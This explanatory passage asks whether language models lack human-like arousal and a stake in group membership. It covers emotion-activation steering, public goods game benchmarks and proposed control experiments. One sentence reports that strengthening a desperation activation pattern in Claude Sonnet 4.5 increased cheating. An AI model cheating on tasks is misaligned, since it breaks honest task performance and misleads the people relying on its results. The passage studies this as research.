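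Bodily arousal is harder to give a model, but researchers can change the activations that represent an emotion. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that this worked in the intended direction in all nine models tested, for emotions such as calm and desperation. Its main figures describe changes in the activations, so they are little evidence of whether stress would affect a model's decisions as it affects people's. In Anthropic's experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.5, strengthening the activation pattern for desperation increased cheating. To test whether the lack of arousal matters for some other effect, researchers could strengthen an emotion pattern without changing the prompt and compare the result with that of a random change of the same size. If the effect appears only with the emotion pattern, it is probably absent in ordinary use because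 the model lacks a comparable state.

A lack of fear of exclusion may explain why some language models don't respond to punishment as people do in a public goods game. Each player decides how much money to put into a common pot, which the experimenter increases and divides equally. In some versions, players can pay to punish others. Punishment raises contributions in human groups, but *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) found that it lowered them in four of nine models, even though most models had made human-like contributions in the first round.

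People may contribute more after punishment because they care about their standing in the group. The models may have had no such stake in membership, or they may have treated the punishment as an attack and withheld money in return. Researchers could test this by training agents in groups that can expel members, where expelled agents lose reward, and training a control group that loses the same reward at random. If only the agents that could be expelled respond to punishment by contributing more, the lack of a stake in membership probably explains the original models' behavior. Adding a threat of exclusion to the prompt would not settle the question, because a model could write what a threatened person would do.
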